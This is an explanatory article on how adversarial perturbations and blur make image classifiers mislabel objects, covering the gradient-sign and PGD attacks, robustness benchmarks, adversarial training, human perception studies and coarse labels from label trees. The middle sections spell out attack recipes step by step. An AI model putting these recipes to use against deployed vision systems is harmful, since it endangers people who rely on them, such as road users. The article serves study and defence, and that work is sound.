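# How blur and small image changes make classifiers mislabel objects, and when a coarser label still holds

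## How a classifier chooses a label, and how "cat" can become "animal"

An image classifier is a program that gives a photograph one label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "dog" or "truck". It learns from many photographs that people have already labelled, and then labels new ones. Good classifiers are accurate on ordinary pictures, but a change too slight for a person to notice can make one return a wrong label, often with high confidence. In a well-known case, researchers added faint noise to a picture of a panda and a classifier labelled it a gibbon. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces attacks of this kind back to 1988, lists attacks on spam filters from 2004, and dates the discovery of an effective method against neural networks to 2013. Accidental changes can also cause errors, such as blur from a moving camera.

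Labelling a cat "truck" is a worse error than labelling it "dog", because a dog is also an animal. Some classifiers can also give "animal" itself as the answer. The result depends on the change to the image, how the classifier gets from pixels to a label, and which labels it can choose from.

### From pixels to scores to probabilities

A computer stores a colour photograph as three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, each between 0 and 255. Programs often divide by 255 so the values run from 0 to 1. In a computer-vision course, Maji (2026) uses a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers. The classifier turns these into ten scores, one for each label on its list.

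The simplest way to compute a score is to multiply each pixel value by a weight, add up the products, and add a constant. Stanford CS231n (2025) gives an example with a four-pixel image whose values are 56, 231, 24 and 2. The weights for "cat" are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0, and the constant is 1.1, so the cat score is 11.2 − 115.5 + 2.4 + 4.0 + 1.1 = −96.8. The dog score for the same image is 437.9, so the classifier chooses "dog". Training adjusts the weights until the right label tends to get the highest score. A deep neural network has many layers of arithmetic between the pixels and the scores, but it also ends with one score per label.

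A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. The textbook chapter *Softmax Regression*, from Dive into Deep Learning, works through an example in which a picture has scores of 1.0 for "cat", 2.2 for "chicken" and 0.3 for "dog". The exponentials are 2.72, 9.03 and 1.35, which total about 13.1, so the probabilities are 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. The classifier returns "chicken" with a confidence of 0.69. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between scores. "Chicken" leads "cat" by 1.2, and e to the power 1.2 is about 3.3, so "chicken" is about 3.3 times as probable.

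The classifier's confidence can rise without any change in its accuracy. Multiplying all three scores by four raises the probability of "chicken" from 69% to 99%. Doing this for every image changes no labels, so the classifier is right exactly as often as before, but it can now be wrong with 99% confidence. Ordinary training can also scale up the scores this way. Dive into Deep Learning explains that once some set of weights gets every training picture right, scaling those weights up still improves the training objective.

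If the chicken photograph is altered little by little until its cat score equals its chicken score, the image lies on the decision boundary between the two labels. Any further change in the same direction changes the label from chicken to cat. These boundaries are flat for the simple weighted sums above. In a deep network they can curve, and a picture that any person would call a chicken may lie very close to a boundary.

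### Finding the direction that does damage

Finding the quickest way to a boundary uses the same mathematics as training. Training relies on the loss, which measures how bad an answer is. The loss is usually minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the true label. For the chicken picture, it is −log 0.69, or about 0.37. If the picture had shown a dog, the loss would have been 2.30.

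The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each adjustable number, and each slope is the rate at which the loss changes as that number changes. In training, the adjustable numbers are the weights. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the slopes for the pixels instead. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* explains that the attacker can use these slopes to find which pixels to darken or lighten very slightly to raise the loss.

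Such small changes can be enough because their effects add up across thousands of values. Suppose the chicken photograph consists of 3,072 values between 0 and 1, and the classifier scores each label with a simple weighted sum. Suppose also that the weights for "chicken" and "cat" differ by only 0.02 at each value. The attacker may change each value by 8/255, or about 0.03. If every change favors "cat", the lead of "chicken" shrinks by 3,072 × 0.02 × 0.0314, or about 1.9. This exceeds the original lead of 1.2, so the label becomes "cat". Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, so they would typically shift the lead by only about 0.035 and the label would stay "chicken".

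Real weights are far less uniform, and in a deep network the gradient changes as the image changes. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack, therefore takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each one. If a step takes the image outside the permitted range of changes, PGD moves it back within that range.

### Aimed changes and accidents

An adversarial perturbation is an image change computed by an optimiser, such as PGD, to make the classifier err while the true label stays the same. The limit on the change is called the budget, written ε. Usually ε is the most that any one pixel value may change, as with the 8/255 above. Some researchers instead limit the overall size of the change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

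Either kind of budget is a stand-in for "looks the same to a person", which is hard to measure, as Ma, Virmaux and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*. The per-pixel budget works poorly for blur because blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. A pixel beside a sharp black-and-white edge can therefore change in brightness by almost half the full range, while the picture still looks only a little soft.

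Attacks can also be untargeted or targeted. An untargeted attack raises the loss for the correct label, here "chicken", and succeeds with any wrong label. A targeted attack lowers the loss for a wrong label chosen in advance, such as "dog". In this example, the targeted attack has to close a larger gap, because "dog" trails "chicken" by 1.9, while "cat" trails it by only 1.2.

In a white-box attack, the attacker can see the model's internals and compute the gradient directly. NIST calls this a very strong assumption, useful mainly for testing a system against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit images and see the output, which may be a full set of scores or just the final label. With scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient from repeated queries. The attacker can also build the perturbation on a different model and try it on the target, which works surprisingly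 often.

A corruption, by contrast, is a change that wasn't designed to fool the model, such as fog, a dirty lens or blur from a shaky hand. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) distinguishes the two by how their damage is measured. Robustness to corruptions is the classifier's average accuracy over the kinds of change that cameras and weather produce, while robustness to adversarial perturbations is its accuracy under the worst change within the budget. In the chicken example, the corruption produces a shift of 0.035 and the adversarial perturbation a shift of 1.9.

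Some deliberate attempts to fool a classifier use image changes that can also happen by accident. NIST describes people who tried to get fraudulent web pages past a commercial detector by cropping, masking or blurring images, without using an optimiser.

### The label tree

A label tree arranges labels from specific to general, with "cat" under "mammal" and "mammal" under "animal". The top label, or root, covers everything (for example, "entity"), and the most specific labels are called leaves. "Cat" is a fine label, and "mammal" and "animal" are coarse labels that contain it. *Hierarchical Selective Classification* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2024) gives the example of a Labrador, which can also be correctly labelled "dog", "canine", "mammal" or "animal" in the same photograph.

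Researchers can usually take the tree from an existing source. For ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs used in much of this research, they can use WordNet, a database of English words organised by meaning. For species, they can use biological taxonomy. Users can also group labels differently, for instance to put labels that are dangerous to confuse in separate groups.

Most classifiers don't use the label tree. They choose only among fine labels such as "cat", so they never output "animal", however blurred the image is. Adding "animal" to the options isn't enough, because every cat is an animal, which makes "animal" always at least as probable as "cat". "Entity", the root of the tree, is at least as probable as either. Valmadre (2022) points out in *Hierarchical classification at multiple operating points* that a program that picks the most probable label in the whole tree therefore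 always gives the root, while one that considers only the leaves, the finest labels, never gives a general answer.

### Four ways to get "animal"

Take a blurred photograph of a cat and a classifier with four labels. It gives "chicken" 0.38, "cat" 0.34, "dog" 0.24 and "truck" 0.04.

The easiest method is to let the classifier choose a label and then look up that label's parent in the tree. If the classifier chooses "chicken", the coarser label is "bird", or "animal" one level higher. The coarser label comes from this lookup, since the classifier itself outputs only "chicken".

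The probability of a coarse label is the sum of the probabilities of all the fine labels beneath it, which makes "mammal" 0.34 + 0.24 = 0.58, "bird" 0.38 and "animal" 0.96. Adding uses more of the classifier's output than looking up which coarse label the most probable fine label belongs to. Here adding gives the correct label, "mammal", whereas the lookup gives "bird".

Liu and Zhuang (2026), in *H²EDL*, show that the top label's probability doesn't reveal how the rest is distributed. If a model gives 0.4 to one variant of the Boeing 737, the other 0.6 may be on other 737 variants, in which case the model is nearly certain of the family, or it may be spread across unrelated manufacturers. Adding the probabilities within each family distinguishes these cases. The sums are only as reliable as the fine-label probabilities, so Goren and colleagues correct the classifier's confidence before adding.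 Some networks instead estimate the coarse label's probability separately and multiply it by the probability of each fine label within the group.

A stopping rule makes "animal" the system's actual output. Goren and colleagues start at the most probable fine label and climb the tree until the summed probability passes a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, the label for the blurred cat changes from "chicken" (0.38) to "bird" (0.38) to "animal" (0.96), where the climb stops.

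A vision-language model, which learns from images and text together, can label a picture "animal" without a tree of labels because it answers in words. It builds the answer piece by piece, choosing each piece from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, again using softmax to calculate the probabilities. "Cat" and "animal" therefore share the same total probability, even though both are true. A model may give "cat" 0.90 and "animal" 0.05 for a picture that plainly shows an animal, so the probability of the word "animal" is not the probability that the picture shows one. The wording of the question can also lead the model to give a general answer when it could have given a specific one.

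### Three answers that are easy to confuse

Suppose a photograph shows a cat, and the coarse label is "animal". "Dog" is the wrong fine label, but it is in the right group because a dog is also an animal. "Truck" is a cross-group error because a truck is not an animal. "Animal" is correct but less specific than "cat".

| Answer | Exact fine label | True of the picture | Inside the right group |
|---|---|---|---|
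| cat | yes | yes | yes |
| dog | no | no | yes |
| animal | no | yes | yes |
| truck | no | no | no |

The usual accuracy measure uses the "exact" column, so the last three answers score equally badly. A coarse-level measure uses the right-hand column, so "dog" counts as correct along with "animal", although "dog" is false. Valmadre measures exactness and truth separately, and only this shows that "animal" is true but not exact.

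Ma and colleagues argue that cross-group errors should be counted separately because they can do far more harm. A driving system that mistakes a pedestrian for a car is more dangerous than one that mistakes a car for a bus. The count depends on how the labels are grouped. Labelling a cat "chicken" is a cross-group error if the groups are mammals and birds, but not if they are animals and vehicles. The count also depends on the number of groups, since a random guess will land in the right group half the time if there are two groups of equal size.

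A classifier may deserve credit for answering "animal" because a true general answer can serve a user better than a false specific one. *Fine-grain Inference on Out-of-Distribution Data with Hierarchical Classification* (2022) relies on that intuition, and Goren and colleagues illustrate it with a hypothetical brain scan. A model assigns a probability of 0.33 to each of three subtypes of malignant tumour. It cannot identify the subtype, but the total probability of "malignant" is 0.99, which is enough for a doctor to act on.

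A scoring method that gives credit for general answers is also easy to exploit. Deng, Krause and colleagues point out in *Hedging Your Bets* that a system answering "entity" to every photograph is always right. It would stay right under any attack. The scoring method therefore also has to measure how much each answer rules out.

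## A panda labelled a gibbon: noise chosen by the gradient

The first adversarial images for deep networks came from a search for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, started with photographs that a network labelled correctly and let an optimiser adjust the pixels. A later review, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), gives the quantity that the optimiser made as small as possible:

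c · ‖x − x′‖² + L(x′, t)

Here x is the original image, x′ is the altered one, and t is the wrong label the attacker chose. The first term is the squared size of the change times a constant c. The second is the loss for label t. The researchers tried different values of c until they found the smallest change that still produced t.

In the paper's best-known pictures, the network labels every altered photograph "ostrich". One of them shows a school bus. The alteration is invisible to a person, but it changes the label from a vehicle to an animal.

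Random noise is much less effective at fooling classifiers. Szegedy and colleagues also worked with MNIST, a collection of small pictures of handwritten digits. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits very hard to read, but a classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 brought its accuracy to zero. When the researchers trained networks on two halves of the digits that shared no pictures, images altered to fool one network often fooled the other, which the quirks of a single training set can't explain.

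### One step along the gradient

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) replaced the slow search with a single calculation. In their example, GoogLeNet, a network trained on ImageNet, labelled a photograph of a panda "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They computed the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value, kept only its sign (plus or minus), multiplied it by 0.007 and added the result to the photograph. GoogLeNet labelled the altered photograph "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

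The noise changed each pixel value by 0.007 on GoogLeNet's internal scale, which is about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image can store, or roughly one level out of 255. On its own, the noise looks like coloured static, and GoogLeNet labelled it "nematode", a kind of worm, with 8.2% confidence. The attack therefore did not work by laying a faint but recognisable gibbon over the panda.

The attack was untargeted, meaning it was designed to cause any wrong label rather than "gibbon" in particular. Because pandas and gibbons are both mammals, a test that scored only "mammal" or "animal" would mark this well-known failure as correct. But other attacks are designed to push the label out of its group.

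The method is easiest to derive for a classifier that computes a weighted sum. Let w be the list of weights, x the image and η the change. The new score is

w · (x + η) = w · x + w · η

so the change adds w · η, which is the sum of each weight times the change at its pixel value. If no value may move by more than ε, each product is largest when the value moves by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign. The best change is therefore η = ε · sign(w), and it raises the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With n weights of average size m, that comes to εmn.

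Suppose an image has 10,000 values, and the "dog" weight minus the "cat" weight is either 0.01 or −0.01 at each one. If every value changes by 2/255, or about 0.00784, in the direction that favours "dog", the "dog" score rises relative to the "cat" score by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.00784, or about 0.78. If the directions are random, the changes mostly cancel, and the shift typically grows only with the square root of the number of values, so it is about 100 × 0.01 × 0.00784, or 0.008. The aligned change therefore shifts the scores about a hundred times as much as the random one, although both change each value by the same amount.

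If the score for "cat" was 0.5 higher than the score for "dog" and these were the only two labels, the classifier gave "cat" a probability of 62%. A change with random signs leaves that probability the same. The aligned change puts "cat" 0.28 behind, so the classifier labels the image "dog" with 57% confidence. At a budget of 8/255, the confidence in "dog" rises to 93%. Continuing the same shift past the boundary is enough to produce high confidence in the wrong label.

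A deep network has no single list of weights. Goodfellow and colleagues treated its loss J as a straight line in the neighbourhood of the image, in which case the gradient plays the part of w. This gives the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here θ stands for the network's weights, y for the true label, and ∇ₓ for the slopes with respect to the pixels. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with the chosen wrong label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

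One such step, with a budget of 0.25 on a 0-to-1 scale, made a simple softmax classifier mislabel 99.9% of the altered MNIST digits. A deeper maxout network mislabelled 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. Changes this large are plainly visible, but MNIST digits are close to pure black and white, and people could still read them easily.

### Many small steps

A straight line is a good guide only near the point where it touches the curve, hence the many small steps of PGD. *Unsupervised Detection of Adversarial Examples with Model Explanations* (2021) describes PGD as a repeated version of the fast gradient sign method. In its usual form the attacker does the following:

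1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values.
3. Move every value by a small step, α, in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Return any value that has moved more than ε from the original to the edge of the budget, and any value below 0 or above 255 to the end of that range.
5. Repeat from step 2, and stop after a fixed number of rounds.

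The experiments in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) use a budget of 8/255 and steps of 2/255, with ten steps when the attack is used for training. If a pixel starts at 100 and its gradient stays positive, PGD raises it to 102, 104, 106 and then 108. The next step would take it to 110, which exceeds the budget, so PGD sets it back to 108. If changes to the other pixels have reversed the gradient at this pixel by then, the following step lowers it to 106. The fast gradient sign method would have moved the pixel straight to 108 and stopped.

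The extra steps make PGD a stronger attack. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made PGD the standard attack in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They tested both attacks on a network they had trained to resist PGD, using CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, and a budget of 8/255. The network kept 56.1% accuracy against the single step and 45.8% against twenty steps of PGD.

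### Why do such small changes work?

Szegedy and colleagues suspected that adversarial images lie in tiny pockets scattered everywhere among ordinary images, much as the rational numbers lie among the reals. Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that networks fail because engineers build them too close to linear to make training easier.

If that is right, wrong labels should fill broad regions that an attacker can reach by moving far enough in a suitable direction. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by moving a picture of a 4 along the gradient-sign direction and recording all ten scores. The scores changed in nearly straight segments and the wrong labels held over a wide range of ε, which fits poorly with the pockets idea.

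Near-linearity may also explain why perturbations transfer between networks. Networks trained for the same task would learn similar weights, so a perturbation in the same direction would hurt them all. To test this, Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial digits with the maxout network and gave them to two simpler classifiers. When the maxout network and a softmax classifier were both wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. The figure was 54.3% for a radial basis function network, which responds only to inputs near stored examples and is much less linear, but that is still high for a choice among nine wrong digits. The researchers concluded that this network also has a strong linear component, but acknowledged that their hypothesis does not explain every shared mistake.

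Another gap in the linear account is that it explains how tiny changes add up but not why the lead over the next label is so small. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that more pixels enlarge the ordinary score along with the adversarial shift. In the example with 10,000 weights of size 0.01, if a typical cat picture differed from a neutral one by 0.1 at each value, always in the direction that favours "cat", its lead would be 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 10, and a shift of 0.78 would not change the label.

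*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) gives another, geometric explanation, relating the distance to the nearest mistake to the error rate under random noise. For example, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each of 10,000 pixel values moves an image a distance of about 0.1 × √10,000 = 10. If the classifier mislabels 1% of such noisy images and the decision boundary nearby is flat, only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and that part has a standard deviation of 0.1. A normal distribution exceeds 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time, so the boundary is 0.233 from the original image.

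A classifier can be 99% accurate under heavy random noise that moves an image a distance of 10, and still make an error when an aimed change moves the image only 0.233. Spread evenly over the image's 10,000 values, the aimed change is 0.0023 per value, less than one level out of 255.

This also explains why Goodfellow and colleagues found that training maxout networks on digits with random noise hardly changed their error rate on fast gradient sign images, which was 86.2% with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so a budget of 0.25 per pixel allows a total distance of 0.25 × √784 = 7. If the noise also has a standard deviation of 0.25, that distance is 28 standard deviations. A boundary might have to be that far away to be out of the attacker's reach, and no practical number of random samples would test for one there.

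The geometric argument doesn't explain why the 1% of mistakes exist, though, or why separate networks make the same ones. High dimension can't be the only cause either, since some networks resist attack far better than others on images of the same size.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) offers a reason for the shared mistakes. Photographs contain faint patterns that predict the label but people don't use. A classifier trained only for accuracy will learn to use these patterns, and an attacker can then alter them without changing anything a person looks at.

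In their main experiment, they took CIFAR-10 training images, chose a random target label for each, and perturbed the image until a standard network gave that label. Then they relabelled the image with the target. A picture of a dog might now be labelled "cat", and to a person the whole training set looked mislabelled. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. It got 63.3% right, where guessing would give 10%. In a harsher version, the target was always the next class on the list, so the visible content was consistently misleading, but the new network still got 43.7% right. It can only have learned this from the perturbations, so they must have carried information about the target classes.

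That is strong evidence that some perturbations contain useful features, but not that all of them do. In a reply, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed perturbations that fooled the network they were made for but did not transfer to other networks. A new network trained on them learned nothing useful about real photographs. The features account also doesn't explain why people ignore these patterns. It is compatible with the other two accounts, though, because a network can rely on many faint but genuine patterns, and an attacker can combine small changes to all of them.

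### Measuring resistance

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly under every change an attacker could make within a stated limit. An attack that finds a change producing a wrong label proves that the classifier is not robust on that image. If an attack fails, a better one might still succeed, so the accuracy measured after an attack is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

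*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) defines certified accuracy as the share of images for which a verifier proves that the classifier is robust to every change within the budget. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, and accuracy under the strongest known attack is an upper bound.

Many early defences seemed stronger than they were because they had been tested against weak attacks. Croce and Hein (2020) responded with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that the user doesn't need to tune. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature survey, reports that they re-evaluated more than 50 defended models with it, and that earlier tests had overestimated robustness by more than ten percentage points in most cases. Two of the four attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one untargeted and one targeted, with different loss functions.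 The third, FAB, looks for the nearest point on the decision boundary. The fourth, Square, changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that help the attack, so it needs the model's scores but no gradients. An image counts as correctly labelled only if all four attacks fail on it.

An experiment on photographs of faces shows why testing a network against one attack isn't enough. In *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), a network trained with a privacy defence called MID identified 95.0% of clean faces correctly. Against the Square attack, with a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), it still identified 88.8% correctly, but this dropped to 16.9% against FAB and 0.9% against each of two versions of PGD. The network misclassified every one of the 1,024 test images under at least one of the four attacks, so its robust accuracy was zero.

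Even among good attacks, the choice of attack affects the measured accuracy. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports results for four robust ImageNet classifiers at 4/255. A ResNet-101 kept 46.5% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD and 42.2% under AutoAttack. Swin-L, the best of the four, kept 63.9% and 62.3%.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, turned the method into a public leaderboard. They exclude defences that randomise the output, run an optimiser on each input or leave the attacker with zero gradients, because such defences often just make gradients hard to use. RobustBench also accepts results from adaptive attacks, which are designed for one particular model. The leaderboard is meant to show the best known estimate, which a stronger attack can only lower. This probably explains why it lists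 MeanSparse, a CIFAR-10 model, at 73.10%, while *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists it at 75.28% under AutoAttack.

### Training on attacked images

The most reliable defence so far is to attack the classifier during training. Goodfellow and colleagues did this in the panda paper, giving equal weight to the loss on clean digits and the loss on digits altered with the fast gradient sign method. They generated new adversarial digits throughout training so that the attack always matched the current weights. The maxout network's error rate on adversarial digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. The network was still 81.4% confident, on average, when it made a mistake.

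Madry and colleagues used PGD in place of the single step. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) sets the procedure out as a min-max problem, in which training looks for the weights θ that minimise

average over (x, y) of max L(θ, x + δ, y), where no value of δ exceeds ε in size

The inner maximum is the attack, in which PGD searches for the permitted change δ that gives the greatest loss on each training picture. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked pictures. Ten PGD steps add about ten gradient calculations to each update, so the method takes much more computation than ordinary training. It can also overfit. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* describes runs in which robust accuracy on test images peaks just after the first cut in the learning rate and then falls as training continues.

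The best entries in the RobustBench model tables, as they stood in May 2026, compare with ordinary training as follows.

| Test set and budget | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | best robust model | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ordinary training | 76.52% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | best robust model | 78.62% | 59.68% |

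The ImageNet tables lag behind the research. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) used giant models and images collected from the web to beat the previous per-pixel record by 11.4 points, which puts it at about 71%. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reached 71.54% under AutoAttack, narrowly the best figure here if it used the usual budget of 4/255. Even at that accuracy, an attacker succeeds on more than a quarter of the images.

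In the table, the robust models are almost as accurate on clean images as the ordinary ones, but they are also much larger. Bunzel compared 184 robust models with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture. On clean images, the robust models were less accurate by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 8.5 points on ImageNet. Ilyas and colleagues would expect this, since adversarial training stops a network from using fragile but informative patterns. In *Rethinking RobustBench*, Pan, Tang and colleagues also question the robust scores. Many top models train on huge numbers of synthetic images, which may inflate the scores if they closely resemble the test images.

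Protection against one kind of change may not extend to another. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 models on 1,000 images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary model got 74.4% right, and the three adversarially trained models got between 22.0% and 38.8%. Fog is an unfavourable case for adversarial training, which helps on average across the common corruptions. Deliberate attacks of other types do worse damage. *Auto-ART* cites a benchmark of 16 models and nine attacks in which worst-case accuracy fell below random guessing.

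### Do the changes affect people?

The definition of an adversarial perturbation assumes that the true label stays the same, which researchers usually take to mean that people don't notice the change or aren't swayed by it. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested whether people are swayed in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They computed perturbations against ten networks at once, with a first layer that imitated how the eye blurs things away from the centre of gaze. Pixel values could change by up to 32/255, which is enough to see.

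In each trial, one of 38 participants saw an image for roughly 60 to 70 milliseconds, then a burst of random patterns that cut short further processing, and then chose between two labels such as "cat" and "dog". As a control, the researchers added the perturbation upside down, which preserved its size and texture but not its alignment with the picture. People made more mistakes with the aligned perturbation than with the inverted one, so the loss of image quality was not the only cause. When an image belonged to neither class, the perturbation made participants more likely to choose the class it targeted.

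A glimpse that short is weak evidence about normal viewing. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit and reduced the maximum perturbation, to as little as 2/255. They showed two altered copies of one photograph side by side, for instance a vase of flowers perturbed towards "cat" in one copy and towards "truck" in the other, and asked which looked more like a cat. Both copies were obviously a vase, but participants picked the one perturbed towards "cat" reliably more often than the 50% expected by chance, even at 2/255.

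So the strict claim that people are unaffected is false, but the effect is far weaker than in a classifier. People show a small bias in a forced comparison, which is much less severe than calling the vase a cat, whereas ordinary networks lose all their accuracy at 4/255 or 8/255.

At 8/255 on tiny CIFAR-10 pictures, the assumption that the true label stays the same begins to fail. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), the source of the leading CIFAR-10 model, predicts that robust accuracy will level off at about 90% however much computing power goes into training. The paper also describes a small study in which people viewed images that had fooled its best model, and estimates that human accuracy levels off near 90% too. Some of the attacked pictures no longer clearly showed their original object. A classifier that misses the original label on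 those pictures may be giving a reasonable answer, so 100% accuracy is the wrong target at that perturbation size.

A network can resist attack and still categorize images differently from people. Reznik and colleagues tested the four robust ImageNet classifiers mentioned above, using an image generator to search for pictures to which two of the classifiers gave different labels with high confidence. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, and ten of them judged each of the 1,008 pictures. Each classifier matched individual people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the pictures made to split it from another classifier. The majority choice of the other participants matched an individual's choice at least 85.0% of the time.

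The figures near 50% are less bad than they sound, because the two classifiers disagreed on every picture. Whenever a person agreed with one, the other was counted as wrong, so their average had to be exactly 50%. A fairer test used 17 other robust models that were not used to make the pictures. These models agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

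Four of the eight labels in that experiment were animals (a bird, a frog, a dog and a lion) and four were vehicles (a ship, a truck, a car and a plane). The researchers used every pairing equally often, so in 576 of the 1,008 pictures one robust classifier favoured an animal while another favoured a vehicle, which means they disagreed on the coarse label too.

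## Ordinary blur: from ImageNet-C to tests of vision-language models in 2026

When a camera shakes or misses focus, light from neighbouring points of the scene lands on the same pixel, and the photograph loses fine detail. An attacker can also design a blur to mislead a particular model, but most tests use simple programs to imitate accidental blur.

### How blur changes a row of pixels

The weights that a program uses to average each pixel with its neighbours form the blur kernel. A simple kernel for a single row of pixels is ¼, ½, ¼, so each new value is half the old value plus a quarter of the neighbour on either side. Suppose a row crosses from a dark object to a light background:

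0, 0, 0, 200, 200, 200

If the same values continue beyond both ends, blurring turns the row into

0, 0, 50, 150, 200, 200

The edge is softer, but it is still in the same place, with a dark side and a light side. Now suppose the row crosses fur with stripes one pixel wide:

0, 200, 0, 200, 0, 200

Every value becomes 100. Plain grey fur would give exactly the same result, so no sharpening program could recover the stripes from this row.

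Wider stripes keep some of their contrast. If smooth stripes repeat every p pixels, this kernel multiplies their contrast by (1 + cos(2π/p))/2. Stripes that repeat every 4 pixels keep half their contrast, while those that repeat every 8 keep 85% and every 40 more than 99%. The number of light-dark cycles in a given width is called the spatial frequency. Blur removes high-frequency detail, such as whiskers and feather patterns, and keeps low-frequency structure, such as the outline of a body.

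The effect of a given blur radius therefore depends heavily on the size of the picture. If a model shrinks a photograph to a quarter of its width before processing it, the shrinking discards stripes that repeat every 4 pixels, so a light blur removes little that the model would have used.

In a whole picture the kernel has two dimensions, and its shape depends on the cause of the blur:

- In Gaussian blur, the weights shrink smoothly with distance from the pixel.
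- Defocus blur imitates a lens that is out of focus. Each point of light spreads into a disc, and the weights inside the disc are roughly equal.
- Motion blur comes from a moving camera. The weights lie along a line, so stripes that run in the direction of movement survive and stripes that run across it fade.
- Zoom blur imitates a camera rushing towards an object. The program averages several enlarged copies of the picture, which leaves the centre fairly sharp and streaks the edges outwards.
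- Glass blur imitates a frosted pane. The usual program smooths the picture and also swaps pixels with others nearby, so some detail ends up in the wrong place.

### Does "animal" outlast "duck"?

If broad categories depend mainly on large shapes, blur should stop people recognising a duck before it stops them recognising an animal. *Object Categorization in Finer Levels Relies More on Higher Spatial Frequencies* (Ashtiani, Kheradpisheh and colleagues, 2017) tested this on people, using grey photographs of ducks, pigeons, cats, dogs and cars, all seen from the side. One version of each picture kept only the low frequencies, up to about 22 light-dark cycles across its width. Participants saw a picture for 12.5 milliseconds, followed by a burst of noise, and then chose between two categories.

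Participants told animals from cars about as accurately with only the low frequencies as with the full picture. They did much worse at telling birds from other animals and ducks from pigeons. When the pictures contained only high frequencies, accuracy was similar for all three tasks.

Near-perfect scores can hide differences, so the researchers repeated the experiment with noise added to the pictures. Accuracy fell, but the pattern stayed the same. Two simple computer models, trained and tested on filtered pictures, also showed the pattern. This suggests that it comes from what the pictures contain rather than from anything special about human vision.

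The design has a weakness, though, because each participant in the "animal" test compared only one kind of animal with cars. A person might only have had to tell ducks from cars, which look much less alike than ducks and pigeons do. The experiment shows that people can still tell very different shapes apart when they are blurred, and a coarse label helps only if its members look unlike everything outside it. "Mammal" would be an unreliable label for a blurred dolphin, which has much the same outline as a shark.

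Craddock, Martinovic and Müller (2013), in *Task and Spatial Frequency Modulations of Object Processing*, called other human evidence "limited and mixed". They describe an experiment by Collin and McMullen in which removing high frequencies made it harder to identify a dog or its breed but did not affect broad categories. Ashtiani and colleagues describe the same experiment as a contrary result, in which low frequencies served the middle level ("dog") best. They suggest that reading a category name before each picture gave that level an advantage. Craddock and colleagues also cite Harel and Bentin, who found that removing either high or low frequencies impaired performance equally at the middle level.

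The evidence that coarser labels still hold under blur is weaker for scenes than for objects. *Flexible time course of spatial frequency use during scene categorization* found that the spatial frequencies people relied on at a given moment did not differ significantly between "indoor or outdoor" and more specific scene labels, though the specific labels required somewhat more visual information.

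Even when an object's outline survives blur, a classifier may not have learned to use it. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites work by Geirhos and colleagues showing that vision models rely heavily on texture, which blur removes. Training can change this. *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning* describes a neural network trained on pictures that started out blurred and gradually became sharper. It learned everyday categories more accurately than a network trained without blur, and the early blur also helped it learn finer categories later.

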